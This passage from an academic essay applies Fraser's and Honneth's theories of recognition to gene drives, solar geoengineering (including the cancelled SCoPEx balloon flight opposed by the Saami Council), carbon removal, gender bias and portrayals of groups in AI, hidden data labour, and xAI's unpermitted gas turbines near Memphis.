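It seems better to use different rules for different questions. Serious effects are the best guide to whose interests count and who should get a hearing. Subjection is a better guide to who should share in making the rules, because people who must obey a rule have a claim to a say in it even when it costs them little. The villagers in B would then be entitled to a hearing now, whatever the law says. They could also demand that the two countries set up a joint body to govern releases near the border, and once it existed they would be entitled to a share in its decisions. (None of this settles whether animals, rivers or ecosystems have interests that count.)

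### Who decides who decides

Someone has to apply any of these rules. Suppose the two countries agree to let the people concerned vote on the release. Somebody must first decide whether the villagers in B are among them. Including the villagers in that decision or excluding them from it already assumes an answer. A vote on who may vote would raise the same question again. Political theorists summarize the problem as "the demos cannot determine the demos", where the demos is the people who rule in a democracy.

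Fraser (2009), in *Disputing the Methods of Justice*, proposes a two-track democratic process for deciding who counts as a stakeholder. Social movements would raise claims about who has been left out, and new global institutions, with fair procedures and elected representatives, would make binding decisions about those claims. She leaves open whether these institutions should resemble courts or parliaments. She rejects leaving the decision to powerful states, because this would favour whoever benefits from the present boundaries. She also rejects leaving it to experts, because the choice is not purely factual and mainstream research may share the blind spots of privileged people.

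Fraser's first answer to the regress is that many people now demand a say in where boundaries lie, so we should treat the problem as a reason to invent institutions. This explains why the problem matters but does not solve it. Her proposal implies a stronger answer. Everyone would be subject to a global body that reviewed boundaries, so by the all-subjected principle everyone would be entitled to representation in it. The regress would stop there because nobody would be excluded.

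At this top level, Fraser's rule includes everyone, as does the humanity principle, which she criticised for including everyone in everything. Her position is consistent because she would include everyone only in decisions about boundaries. The more serious difficulty is practical, because no such body exists, and its founders would have to decide whether to give equal weight to each country or to each person before anyone had the authority to make that choice. The two arrangements could easily produce different verdicts on the same release.

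Fraser's hope that "good-enough" deliberation will make each round fairer than the last is reasonable for decisions that people can reverse. If a town leaves some residents out of a debate about bus fares, it can hear them next year and change the fares. A gene drive that has spread through a mosquito population may be impossible to reverse, so a fairer debate afterwards would come too late for the people the first debate left out.

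The order of events therefore matters more for gene drives than for most technologies. Country A's agency could publish a provisional list of the communities it plans to consult on both sides of the border, and let anyone left out appeal to a regional body before the release. It could also start by releasing sterile males, as the researchers did in Bana, because their modification dies out with them and leaves time to correct the list. The agency would still draw up the first list, but the villagers in B could challenge it while the decision to release a gene drive could still be changed.

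## Solar geoengineering research and whose agreement it needs

Solar geoengineering means deliberately reflecting some sunlight back into space to cool the earth. The most studied method, stratospheric aerosol injection, would spread fine particles such as droplets of sulphuric acid about 20 kilometres up. Large volcanic eruptions have a similar cooling effect. Risse (2023), in *On the Role of Solar Geoengineering in Combatting Climate Change*, cites estimates that the injections would cost billions or perhaps tens of billions of dollars a year, while replacing fossil fuels would cost trillions. But the carbon dioxide would stay in the air, so someone would have to keep adding particles, and if they stopped suddenly, the suppressed warming would return quickly. The injections might also damage the ozone layer or disrupt monsoons. A programme run by a few countries would affect all the others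 whether or not they had agreed to it, just as a gene-drive release could affect the villagers across the border.

### Horton and Keith on the global poor

Joshua Horton and David Keith argued in "Solar Geoengineering and Obligations to the Global Poor" (2016) that there is a prima facie duty to research the technology, meaning a duty that holds unless something weightier overrides it. The philosopher Marion Hourdequin (2018), in *Climate Change, Climate Engineering, and the ‘Global Poor’*, reconstructs their argument in ten steps, which can be shortened to six:

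1. Climate change will hurt poor countries most, although rich countries got most of the benefit from burning fossil fuels.
2. This is unfair, so there is a duty to reduce the harm.
3. Cutting emissions does little in the near term, and it may cost poor people more because they spend a larger share of their income on energy.
4. Adapting to climate change works only locally and is expensive, so poor countries can afford the least of it.
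5. Solar geoengineering would be cheap and would work everywhere, and the poor would gain most from it.
6. There is therefore a duty to research it for the sake of developing countries.

The argument gives weight to the people whom heat and storms will harm in the next few decades, even if emissions fall fast. Hourdequin objects that it treats poor countries' inability to afford adaptation as fixed, when this is partly the result of rich countries not paying for it. She asks why rich countries would run a geoengineering programme in the interests of the poor if they care too little to pay for adaptation. Horton and Keith answer that a country cooling the planet for its own benefit might help the poor as a by-product. This might be true of average temperature, but it gives poor countries no protection where interests conflict, for example if the cooling that suits one region reduces another's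 rainfall.

Hourdequin mainly objects that Horton and Keith never discuss consulting the people they want to help. She calls this paternalism, acting for someone's supposed good without their consent. Horton and Keith also assume that everyone weighs risks against benefits as they do, but some people may care more about who controls the climate.

Research is less obviously paternalistic than deployment. Scientists who develop a malaria vaccine do not wrong anyone by starting before the future patients have agreed, because each patient can still refuse the injection. But a country could not refuse the cooling that solar geoengineering would cause. Hourdequin adds that the mere ability to cool the planet would give rich countries power over others, as possessing nuclear weapons does. She accepts in a note that someone might defend research as giving people more options, but thinks this defence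 would work only if the most vulnerable people also gained those options.

### What parity and recognition require of researchers

Hourdequin's own standard combines recognition with participatory parity, which she takes from Fraser. For parity, she relies on the all-affected principle, which Fraser had given up ten years earlier. Because the technology would have worldwide effects, the principle gives everyone a claim to take part in decisions about it, directly or through representatives. Recognition requires participants to take seriously what others say, including people who do not think in terms of costs and benefits. If officials at a hearing can record only risks, someone who attends because they think it wrong to control the weather at all has no real say.

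This means settling who makes decisions about solar geoengineering research before deciding whether to do it. Hourdequin thinks surveys and consultations are unlikely to be enough, especially when experts have already set the questions. She thinks participants need money and knowledge to take part on equal terms, and that more of the research should happen in the countries it is supposed to help. She also asks researchers to develop habits such as patience and humility about what they know.

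Hourdequin's standard is in some tension with her charge of paternalism. The charge depends on people not having consented, but she says explicitly that the all-affected principle requires only a real chance to take part, not consent. Even after a perfectly fair process, research might go ahead despite a country's vote against it, supposedly for that country's own good. That seems acceptable for research, since requiring everyone's consent would give every country a veto.

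### Care and dependence

Wylie Carr and Christopher Preston interviewed people from the South Pacific, the North American Arctic and sub-Saharan Africa, all vulnerable regions. In their 2017 article, which Hourdequin quotes, they reported that many did not categorically oppose research. Their overriding worry was that climate engineering could further weaken the self-determination of peoples with a long history of oppression. They also feared that researchers would not study the aspects of climate that mattered most to their lives. One interviewee said it was "scary as hell to be dependent on some other person" for the weather.

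Preston and Carr later connected recognition with the ethics of care in "Recognitional Justice, Climate Engineering, and the Care Approach" (2018). Care ethicists start from the fact that people depend on one another, and ask whether those with power pay attention to the particular needs of those without it. Fraser starts instead from people's standing as peers, so she would ask whether a Pacific island state has an equal voice on the body that controls an injection programme. A care ethicist would also ask what the islanders need from the climate, how they experience relying on strangers for it, and who will look after them if the programme fails.

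This adds something, because an equal vote would not end the islanders' dependence on whoever flies the aircraft. But care is a weak safeguard on its own. Horton and Keith also say they are acting out of concern for the poor, and powerful people can be attentive and still refuse to give up control. Care has to be combined with something like parity, so that the people receiving it can say when it has gone wrong.

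### Harvard's balloon

The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, was a Harvard project led by Keith and the chemist Frank Keutsch. They wanted to release a small quantity of particles from a high-altitude balloon and measure how the particles behaved. In 2019 Harvard set up an outside advisory committee to oversee the project. The team planned a first flight for June 2021 from the Esrange Space Center near Kiruna in northern Sweden, which lies in Sápmi, the Sámi homeland.

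The balloon would not have released anything. The state-owned Swedish Space Corporation, which was to fly it, said in its *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* (2021) that the flight was meant to test systems for steering, power, navigation and communication. The corporation would go ahead only if the committee recommended the flight and the corporation itself judged it lawful and "ethically appropriate".

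On 24 February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents Sámi organisations in Sweden, Norway, Finland and Russia, wrote to the committee together with three Swedish environmental groups. In their open letter, *Regarding SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation* (Saami Council, 2021), they complained that, as far as they knew, the project had arranged the flight without any dialogue with the Swedish government, Swedish researchers, civil society or the Sámi. Harvard had also chosen a committee made up almost entirely of US citizens or residents, with nobody from Sweden. The signatories refused to consider the test flight separately from the particle release it was meant to prepare for. They saw "no acceptable reasons" for conducting the project in Sweden or anywhere else, and said that development of the technology must not advance without "full, global consensus", which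 is a far stronger demand than consultation.

Keith disputed part of this, saying that the team had consulted Swedish researchers and the government, and had offered to talk to the Saami Council after it raised concerns (Kahn and Levien, 2021, *SEAS Researchers Postpone Test Flight for Controversial Geoengineering Project To Block Sun*). Åsa Larsson-Blind, the council's vice president, acknowledged that the first test carried limited risks, but said the council had declined to meet because a dialogue "would be seen as a negotiation", implying that the flights could go ahead after some adjustments.

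On 31 March the committee recommended suspending test flights in Sweden until it had heard from the public, including the Sámi. The Keutsch Group said it fully supported the recommendation. The corporation cancelled the June flight. It said it did so "in agreement with Harvard", but Risse writes that the government ordered the cancellation. Dunleavy (2021), in *An Indigenous Group's Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice*, reports that the project had originally planned to ask for the public's views only once the tests with particles began.

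The committee's remedy addressed the complaint about procedure, but the council objected more deeply to the technology itself. A listening exercise in Sweden could have led the committee to advise against flights there, but it could not have ended the project. In June the council, supported by more than 35 Indigenous organisations, asked Harvard to end it.

The flight never took place. In late 2023 the researchers told the committee that they intended to suspend SCoPEx, and in March 2024 the university announced that the experiment had ended. In its closing statement, the SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024) recommended that any future flight begin with thorough engagement with people near the launch site. In *Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance*, its co-chair Shuchi Talati (2024) conceded that Harvard had created the committee "a bit too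 late", after the researchers had designed the experiment, and had set it up for a flight inside the United States. She still thinks it offers a model that others can improve.

### Why the Sámi should have had a say

The flight would have had a negligible physical effect, and Esrange had already launched hundreds of balloons, so it is not obvious which rule for deciding who counts would have given the Sámi a say.

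Under the all-affected principle, whose agreement was needed depends on what was being decided. Flying one balloon without particles would not seriously affect anyone, but developing a technology that could alter the climate would affect everyone. In the second case the Sámi would count, but they number at most about 100,000, or roughly one in 80,000 people worldwide.

The signatories were right that people can lose their say if researchers divide a programme into steps that are each too small to matter. By the time one step has a serious effect, a government may have spent years and a lot of money on the earlier ones. But this reasoning can go too far, because a computer simulation is also an early step towards geoengineering, and people may learn from it that they should not use the technology. It would be better to agree in advance on a few points at which a wider group decides whether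 to continue, including one before the first outdoor release.

Under the all-subjected principle, Sámi in Sweden have a claim because the Swedish state governs them and owned the company that would have flown the balloon. But someone in Stockholm has the same claim, and Sámi in Norway have none. The membership principle gives much the same result, and the humanity principle includes everyone.

A better ground for the Sámi claim is that the launch site is in their homeland. Campaigners argued in *Widespread opposition to solar geoengineering halts test flight* (Geoengineering Monitor) that the project violated the Sámi right to free, prior and informed consent under the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. The declaration asks states to seek such consent before approving projects that affect Indigenous lands, and one could doubt whether a balloon that releases nothing affects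 the land. But someone who holds a meeting in my garden without asking has wronged me even if they damage nothing. On this view the Sámi claim concerns authority over a place, as Indigenous claims do for Coulthard and as the herders' claim on Fosen partly did, and it does not depend on physical harm.

This justifies a right to refuse flights from Esrange, but not a veto over flights elsewhere. Keith told reporters that the team might move the test to the United States, and Larsson-Blind replied that Indigenous peoples would oppose it there too, because it "goes to the core of our worldview". On whether the test should happen at all, the Sámi have the same claim to be heard as everyone else whose climate could be affected.

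Keith says the team spoke to Swedish scientists and officials beforehand but approached the council only after the council had expressed concern. Under Fraser's theory, this also raises a question about status, because it suggests a habit of treating some people as the natural ones to ask. The evidence for this is limited, since the team had also put off consulting the rest of the Swedish public.

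### Risse's reply on Harvard's behalf

Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, asks how much it should matter to the university that the objection came from Indigenous people. He thinks it should matter a great deal, but not because of recognition. He accepts that Indigenous peoples have wrongly been denied recognition, but sets that point aside.

Risse argues that people alive today can easily favour themselves when deciding what to do about climate change, because future generations are not there to object. He says the best available correction is to bring the whole range of human thinking about nature into the debate. Many Indigenous peoples hold a view close to *ecocentrism*, according to which ecosystems and species have value of their own and humans are their caretakers. This view developed over thousands of years and differs sharply from the one that produced the crisis, so excluding it would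 leave out the kind of perspective the debate most needs.

Risse nevertheless concludes that Harvard should tell the council that it respectfully disagrees, find another site for SCoPEx and bring more Indigenous thought into its teaching and decisions. He thinks research should continue because the world may come to need the technology, and that even a caretaker of nature might use it. But supporting research in public changes what others do, so its supporters have a duty to help stop governments from using it as an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. Supporters of a moratorium have a similar duty to help emission cuts succeed.

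Risse's argument gives a good reason to read Indigenous philosophy, but a weaker one to listen to the Saami Council in particular. If the Sámi matter because their outlook corrects ours, a university could satisfy Risse by inviting a few scholars who know that outlook well, and the council's objection to a launch in Sápmi would carry no special authority. The objection would also matter less whenever Sámi people did not hold the expected view. Risse recognises some of this danger, warning that others may once again use Indigenous cultures for their own purposes. A recognition theorist would say the council deserved an answer because it speaks for a people with a stake in the place, whether or not their philosophy was useful to others.

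### Whether stopping research silences other people

Legal Planet's *Solar Geoengineering and Public Engagement Trolling* (2021) makes the opposite complaint, that Harvard listened to the wrong people. It argues that the flight posed no local risk, so Swedes had no better claim to be consulted than anyone else. Sweden ranks fifth among the countries least vulnerable to climate change. People in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia have far more to lose if research comes too late, and nobody consulted them about the delay. The post also suggests that some opponents demand public engagement because it slows research down, and would reject the research however well the engagement went.

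The point about the absent majority is a good one, but it applies equally to the decision to start SCoPEx, because nobody had consulted those people about that either. It is a reason to ask them before going ahead. The opponents openly rejected the whole technology in the February letter, but people who oppose a project outright can still be right that its procedure was unfair.

A related dispute concerns colonialism. Stephens and Surprise (2020), in *Hidden injustices of advancing solar geoengineering research*, argue that advancing the research is itself unjust because its advocates are a small group of mostly white men at elite institutions in rich countries, funded largely by billionaires or their foundations. Taiwo and Talati (2022), in *Who Are the Engineers?*, respond to calls to abandon the research on such grounds by describing this kind of argument as itself "performatively colonial",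 and recommend more inclusive governance instead.

This charge has some force. Suppose a scientist in Dhaka wants to know whether stratospheric particles would weaken the monsoon. If universities and funders in Europe and North America declare the subject closed to protect people like her, they have decided for her what she needs, which is what Hourdequin accuses Horton and Keith of doing. Inés Camilloni, an Argentine climate scientist, argues for an inclusive approach in *If geoengineering is ever deployed in a climate emergency, transparency is key* (2026) and warns against letting the technology be shaped "behind closed doors".

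But views in vulnerable countries differ. Many of the people Carr and Preston interviewed were open to research, while African environment ministers called in 2023 for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering. A government can, without contradiction, oppose using the technology and want its own scientists to study it. The charge is therefore a strong one against people in rich countries who want to end all research on others' behalf. It is much weaker against the Sámi, who were refusing to host a test in their own homeland, although it can be made against their demand for a halt everywhere.

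### Experiments after SCoPEx

Harvard's decision did not stop outdoor work. Wake Smith (2025) lists several other cases in *Field Experiments*. In 2022 the American company Make Sunsets launched balloons containing sulphur dioxide from Mexico without asking anyone, and the Mexican government announced a ban in response. In 2024 the city council of Alameda, California, stopped researchers from testing a cloud-brightening method by spraying sea salt from the deck of an old aircraft carrier. Smith expects future stratospheric experiments to need the backing of a state, and suggests that the far south would be technically harder but politically simpler. Choosing a place with few neighbours to object may avoid conflict, but it does not secure people's agreement.

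Funding has grown too. In May 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments. Stardust, an Israeli-founded company, raised $60 million that October to develop its own particles and equipment. Talati (2025) observes in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* that experiments visible to the public have met strong opposition and sometimes cancellation, while similar work advances where fewer people can see it. If so, researchers may have learned the wrong lesson from SCoPEx, which is that announcing their plans and setting up a committee makes an experiment easier for opponents to stop.

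Binding rules would reduce that advantage, but there are few. In 2010 the parties to the UN biodiversity convention adopted a decision against geoengineering, but it is not legally binding and allows small experiments, according to Mongabay's *Geoengineering gains momentum but governance is lacking critics say* (2024). In *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024), members of the Harvard committee argue that standard or central rules adopted in advance can lessen tensions. Others would give the public less say in the decision. SilverLining's *Comment on Proposed Governance Framework for Harvard University's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment* recommends that public engagement not directly influence any small experiment. In *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?*, O'Loughlin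 and Visioni (2025) propose judging small experiments by their rigour, safety, usefulness and transparency. The Swedish flight could have met all four criteria even if the Sámi had said no, provided Harvard had told them about it in good time.

### Carbon removal

The other main kind of geoengineering is removing carbon dioxide from the air, where the people with the most at stake are often easier to identify. Paiusco (2026), in *Recognition in climate justice*, applies Fraser's status model to methods that use land, such as growing crops, burning them for energy and storing the carbon dioxide underground. The plantations may displace communities, especially in parts of sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America where institutions may be too weak to prevent land-grabbing and where many Indigenous people live.

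Paiusco argues that the ethics of carbon removal has concentrated on how to distribute its burdens and benefits. She starts from the philosopher Simon Caney's view that climate justice should be considered together with other questions of justice, and extends it to procedure and recognition. Fraser's model fits this problem well. Where the law does not accept herders' customary claims to land, as in Senegal's Ferlo region, a government could lease their pasture to an energy company without asking them. Compensation would be an affirmative remedy, while legal rights to the land would give them the standing to negotiate or refuse.

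Pues, Bridel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking carbon dioxide removal*, reviewed 177 studies of public views on carbon removal published between 2002 and 2025. Researchers and participants from the Global North dominated the studies, which tended to measure support while giving people little opportunity to dissent. Such a study might ask a herder to rate a plantation out of five, but not whether anyone had the right to offer her grazing land to a company.

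## Artificial intelligence: portrayals of people, hidden labour and data centres

Like the researchers who survey opinion on carbon removal, some AI developers ask people for their views, in this case on how a chatbot should describe the group they belong to. The developers then train the chatbot to match the answers. Some philosophers object that this treats a question about people's standing as a question about accuracy. People also claim recognition in disputes over the work that goes into AI and over the places where companies build data centres, but much of the complaint in both is about other things, such as pay or permits.

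### Gender bias in Honneth's terms

*The Struggle for AI's Recognition* (Waelen and Wieczorek, 2022) applies Honneth's three forms of recognition to gender bias in AI. Most of its examples are systems that classify people, rank them or respond to their voices.

Some of these systems misidentify women. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong about darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, and about lighter-skinned men 0.8% of the time. Speech recognition also tends to work less well for women's voices. Waelen and Wieczorek acknowledge that identifying someone differs from recognising her in Honneth's sense. But they argue that a company treats women as less important users when it sells a product that works much worse for them. They count this as a failure of love, because it ignores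 women's needs, and of esteem, because it suggests that women matter less to society.

More accurate identification would not always remedy misrecognition. Police could use a camera that identifies Black women as reliably as white men and still treat the women without respect, and some of the women might prefer that the camera could not identify them.

Other systems repeat stereotypes. Waelen and Wieczorek mention credit programs that give women lower limits than men, advertising systems that show women different jobs than men, and voice assistants with female names that stay polite however rudely people speak to them. Their best example is software for hiring and promotion that gives no value to years spent raising children. The software applies a standard of achievement that leaves out work women have mostly done, which is also Honneth's complaint about how housework is treated.

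Developers also overlook women's needs. For a long time Apple's health software could not track menstruation, and some fitness apps assume that people carry their phones in a pocket rather than a handbag. Waelen and Wieczorek describe this too as a failure of love, a category they extend from violence and abuse to neglect. This is hard to accept, because people don't expect a close attachment from a phone manufacturer. It would be simpler to call it a failure of respect or esteem, since the company had too little regard for half its customers.

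The claim that such products damage women's self-confidence and self-esteem also needs better evidence. Waelen and Wieczorek admit that it is a strong claim and call for research on it. The studies they cite found that Instagram lowered some users' self-esteem and that people who missed the targets on their fitness trackers felt anxious and powerless. These studies suggest that technology can affect how people see themselves, but they do not show that biased software does.

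The article's practical advice doesn't depend on that claim. Developers can use more representative data, sell voice assistants without a default gender and give women an equal say in design. Waelen and Wieczorek add that such measures leave in place the social norms that produced the biased data. This is plausible for hiring, where the software learns from employers' past decisions, but less so for face classification, where better photographs may be enough.

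### Whether software can misrecognise anyone

One might object that software cannot misrecognise anybody, because only a being with attitudes can give or withhold regard, and a program that sorts photographs has no attitudes.

Waelen and Wieczorek argue that the software mediates misrecognition between people, because it passes on and amplifies prejudices that developers hold or that the training data contain. They do not claim that it is an agent. They compare it to property law. Two neighbours recognise each other as owners partly through laws and courts, which shape how each treats the other. Honneth himself says in his debate with Fraser that language and culture mediate people's experiences of recognition.

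The objection that software has no attitudes has little force against Fraser. A marriage law has no attitudes either, but it can still give some couples a lower standing than others. On her account, it matters whether the software has become part of how an institution treats people, as when a bank uses it to set credit limits. An insulting answer that nobody acts on would not be enough to count as misrecognition.

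Honneth's theory requires somebody who withholds recognition, and that person can be hard to find. The designers of a fitness app may have overlooked handbags because they carried their own phones in their pockets, which looks like an honest mistake. But if women report the fault and the company leaves it for years because a repair would cost too much, the company has decided that their needs are not worth the money. Honneth's theory gives grounds to criticise that decision even if nobody involved dislikes women.

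Users may still feel that the system itself has slighted them, since people easily treat a talking device as a person. As with other feelings of disrespect, this is a reason to look for a wrong but does not prove that there is one. The objection also affects friendlier uses of chatbots. If software has no regard to withhold, it has none to give, so its praise cannot supply the esteem that Honneth thinks people need, however pleasant it is to read. (Whether AI systems could themselves be owed recognition is a separate question.)

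### Inaccuracy and lost standing

Researchers on AI fairness already distinguish *distributive* fairness, which concerns systems that help decide who gets a loan, a job or parole, from *representational* fairness, which concerns how systems depict people. Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, say that most research has dealt with distributive fairness, partly because it is easier to measure who gets what than what a depiction means. They think representational fairness has become more urgent with generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. A credit program assesses people only as borrowers, but a chatbot may describe any group in any context. It also infers which groups its users belong to and adapts its answers, and it can pose as a member of a group if asked.

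Researchers often treat a bad portrayal as an inaccurate one. To correct it, they collect opinions or ratings from the group portrayed, train the model to reproduce them, and measure how closely its answers match. Engelmann and Susser accept that inaccuracy is a useful warning sign. But they argue that a demeaning output is unjust because it lowers people's standing and so makes it harder for them to meet Fraser's standard of taking part in society as peers.

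On this view, a picture can misrepresent a culture without harming its people, as when an image generator puts the wrong pattern on a Norwegian sweater. But if the generator draws a man in a turban whenever someone asks for a picture of a suspicious passenger, this may affect how airport staff treat Sikhs. Engelmann and Susser give three ways AI can lower a group's standing: associating it with less valued roles, stereotyping or demeaning it, and leaving out the symbols that define it. They add that when a model trained mostly on Western texts explains other cultures in terms alien to them, this may be what Fraser calls cultural domination.

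Their argument improves the debate, but it makes injustice harder to prove. Checking whether a wedding custom exists is much easier than showing that a chatbot's description of it keeps people from being hired or listened to, especially when films and newspapers have described the custom the same way for decades. Fraser's theory requires an institutionalised pattern, so a researcher would have to study many outputs and what teachers, employers and officials do with them.

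### Three problems with accuracy as a remedy

The first problem Engelmann and Susser raise is that an accurate portrayal can repeat an unjust fact. They cite Safiya Noble, a scholar of search engines, who found that image searches for doctors returned mostly men and searches for nurses mostly women. This was more or less accurate in the United States at the time, but it arguably reinforced the idea that women belong in the less respected job. That is a reason to show a higher proportion of female doctors than exists in reality. They also note reasons against this, since people need to be able to trust what such systems show them, and they think the public should decide.

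Accuracy and equal standing conflict less than they seem to, because many systems exaggerate existing imbalances. Suppose 60% of a country's doctors are men. An image generator that always draws the most typical doctor will draw a man every time, so making it accurate would raise the share of women from zero to 40%. Only someone who wants more than 40% has to choose between accuracy and equal standing.

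It can also be unclear who has the authority to say what is accurate. Suppose the male leaders of a religious group say that women do not teach in it, although some already do. A developer who consults "the community" will probably hear from the leaders, and a chatbot could then repeat their account to everyone who asks. Fraser's test for parity within a group would help here.

The last problem is that groups have no fixed essence. People belong to several at once, members disagree about what the group stands for, and its customs change. Any single "accurate" description therefore favours one side of a disagreement. Engelmann and Susser point out that a common method of training chatbots, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, makes this worse. Human judges compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a numerical score, and the chatbot learns to produce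 answers that score highly. This averages the judges' preferences, however diverse the judges are.

An invented example shows how much disagreement training can remove. Suppose 60 of 100 members of a group prefer description A of their weddings and 40 prefer description B. In the standard model of such choices, the two descriptions' scores differ by the natural logarithm of 60/40, or only about 0.41. Training then pushes the chatbot towards the higher score, with a penalty for moving too far from how it answered before. If the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the odds of A over B are multiplied by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A chatbot that gave each description half the time before training would then give A about 98% of the time, even though 40 of the 100 members prefer B and nobody intended to ignore them.

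### Participatory design and its limits

In *participatory design*, the people a system affects help define the problem, create the data and judge the results. Engelmann and Susser value this approach because it shows that someone always chooses how a model portrays people. But they doubt that it can settle what just recognition requires. The company usually decides who takes part, what they may discuss, and whether their answers change the model. Harvard's advisory committee on solar geoengineering had a similar weakness.

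Even with better invitations, developers would still have to give a model a definite target. They can average people's conflicting views, give some views more weight, or train several models, and each option favours some members over others. Engelmann and Susser quote Fraser's remark that parity "cannot be calculated by an algorithmic metric or method". They conclude that citizens have to argue in public about which portrayals lower people's standing and which remedies would help.

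This is right but incomplete, because a public debate may take years and a chatbot has to answer users in the meantime. The people it portrays badly may also have the least influence in that debate, which is an example of the general circularity in Fraser's theory. If the same chatbot serves many countries, it is also unclear which public should decide.

In the meantime, when someone asks what the Muslim headscarf means, developers could have their chatbot report that Muslim women disagree and explain what different women say. This is harder for an image generator, because it has to draw something. Companies could also let groups put items on the consultation agenda, and could publish their reasons whenever they reject a request. They would still make the final decision, but it would be harder for them to hold a consultation that changes nothing.

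### The people who do AI's hidden work

AI systems depend on people who label images, compare answers and remove violent or abusive material. In *Artificial intelligence as heteromation*, Nemer and Sobral (2025) call them ghost workers, crowdworkers and microtaskers, and write that their jobs are often precarious and low-paid while others present AI as self-sufficient. The sociologist Casilli (2024) compares such work to housework, which earlier theorists also described as labour that society failed to recognise. He includes ordinary users, who produce valuable data without thinking of it as work.

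In *Making AI work*, Waelen and Deranty (2026) apply Honneth's theory to the whole chain of AI production. They begin by comparing the AI industry to the skyscraper that Max Horkheimer, a founder of the Frankfurt School, used in 1930 to describe capitalist society. It has capitalists at the top and misery in the foundations, and the people on its upper floors have a beautiful view of the stars. Researchers in law, sociology and geography have documented bad working conditions in the industry, but Waelen and Deranty think these researchers have said too little about why precarious or exploitative work is unjust.

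They answer that the different harms are all ways of misrecognising people, both as workers and as inhabitants of the "majority world", the poorer countries where most of humanity lives. These harms include precarious conditions, the hiding of labour from public view, and large inequalities of power between companies and workers. They accept that a critic could start with exploitation or alienation instead, but they prefer Honneth because social, cultural and geopolitical power, as well as economic inequality, contribute to these harms.

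Recognition theory describes some of these wrongs well. In the Polytechnique Insights interview *AI the invisible yet very real work of data workers*, Casilli says that data workers are mainly between 18 and 35 and overqualified, and that many work in isolation at home. Some work on tools that foreign governments could later use against them. Higher wages would not put that right, because a worker in this position needs to know what the work is for and to be able to refuse it. A company that withholds this information does not treat the worker as someone with a right to judge the work.

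The theory is less helpful on pay. Companies can send labelling to whichever country does it most cheaply, as happened with the programmers whose jobs moved abroad. If every chatbot displayed the names of the people who had labelled its data, the public might esteem them more, but their wages could easily stay the same. Minimum rates, secure contracts and the power to bargain would do more for them. One of the researchers in the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers investigate their own workplaces, instead defends a Marxist approach, while also questioning it. That approach has the advantage of starting with who controls the work and who profits from it.

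It is also unclear whether hiding labour is wrong in itself. Hardly anyone knows who assembled their refrigerator, and this does not insult the people who did. Hiding becomes an injustice when it prevents workers from making claims, for example because labour inspectors do not know they exist or the workers cannot find one another to form a union. Casilli himself rejects the word "invisible" for this work.

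Honneth's more recent work may suit the problem better than his account of esteem. Normative Orders' *The Working Sovereign* summarises his argument that people can take part in democratic decisions only if the division of labour is transparent and fairly regulated. Citizens cannot debate how AI companies use labour if the companies conceal it. But Honneth writes about the working conditions a democratic community needs, and someone in Kenya who labels data for an American company has no vote in the United States.

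Fraser's all-subjected principle is useful here because a platform sets enforceable rules about who gets tasks, how much they pay and when it may close a worker's account. The Kenyan worker is plausibly subject to those rules in Fraser's sense, which would give him a claim to a say in them wherever he lives. His claim would be stronger than that of someone in California who is not subject to the platform's rules.

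### Gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Data centres house the computers that train and run AI systems, and the largest use as much electricity as a city. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, has used gas turbines to power its data centres near Memphis, Tennessee. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), whose local chapter went to court over the Warren County landfill in 1982, has sued the company.

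The dispute began at Colossus 1, xAI's first site in Memphis. According to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), people in Boxtown, a nearby neighbourhood that is historically and still mostly Black, fought turbines that the company was running without air permits. The Shelby County Health Department permitted 15 turbines at the site in July 2025.

The lawsuit concerns a second plant less than ten miles away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. It supplies Colossus 2, a Memphis data centre that runs the chatbot Grok. The complaint says that xAI and a subsidiary installed 27 turbines there between August and December 2025 without an air permit. It also says that tens of thousands of people live, study, work or worship in the immediate area, and that a much larger share of them are Black than in the country as a whole. Earthjustice, one of the two legal organisations that represent the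 NAACP, says on its page *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* that the nearest homes are half a mile from the plant and an elementary school is a mile away.

Each year the 27 turbines could together emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, as well as 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. Under the federal Clean Air Act, a plant that could emit 250 tons of such a pollutant a year generally needs a permit before construction begins and has to use the best available pollution controls.

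xAI's defence is that Mississippi told it that it did not need one. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that in July 2025 the state's environmental regulator called the turbines mobile, because each sat on a trailer, and temporary, because each would stay for less than 12 months. A company that asks the regulator and follows its answer has not obviously shown contempt for anyone. But the federal rule for turbines says that a stationary one may be "mounted on a vehicle for portability", and the regulator's answer is hard to reconcile with that.

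In February 2026 the regulator held one public hearing on the permits, with only a few days' notice, and later approved them, according to *Musk's xAI Sued by NAACP for Illegally Polluting Gas Turbines*. People of Color in Tech's *NAACP Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Pollution From Data Centers* (2026) says that the permit allows 41 turbines and that the NAACP and two other groups have appealed against it. The NAACP sued xAI in federal court in April. In May it asked the court for an emergency order because xAI had brought in six more large turbines, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*. In a filing on 12 June, the NAACP counted 57 turbines without permits, according to *Trump admin tries to block Clean Air Act lawsuit*.

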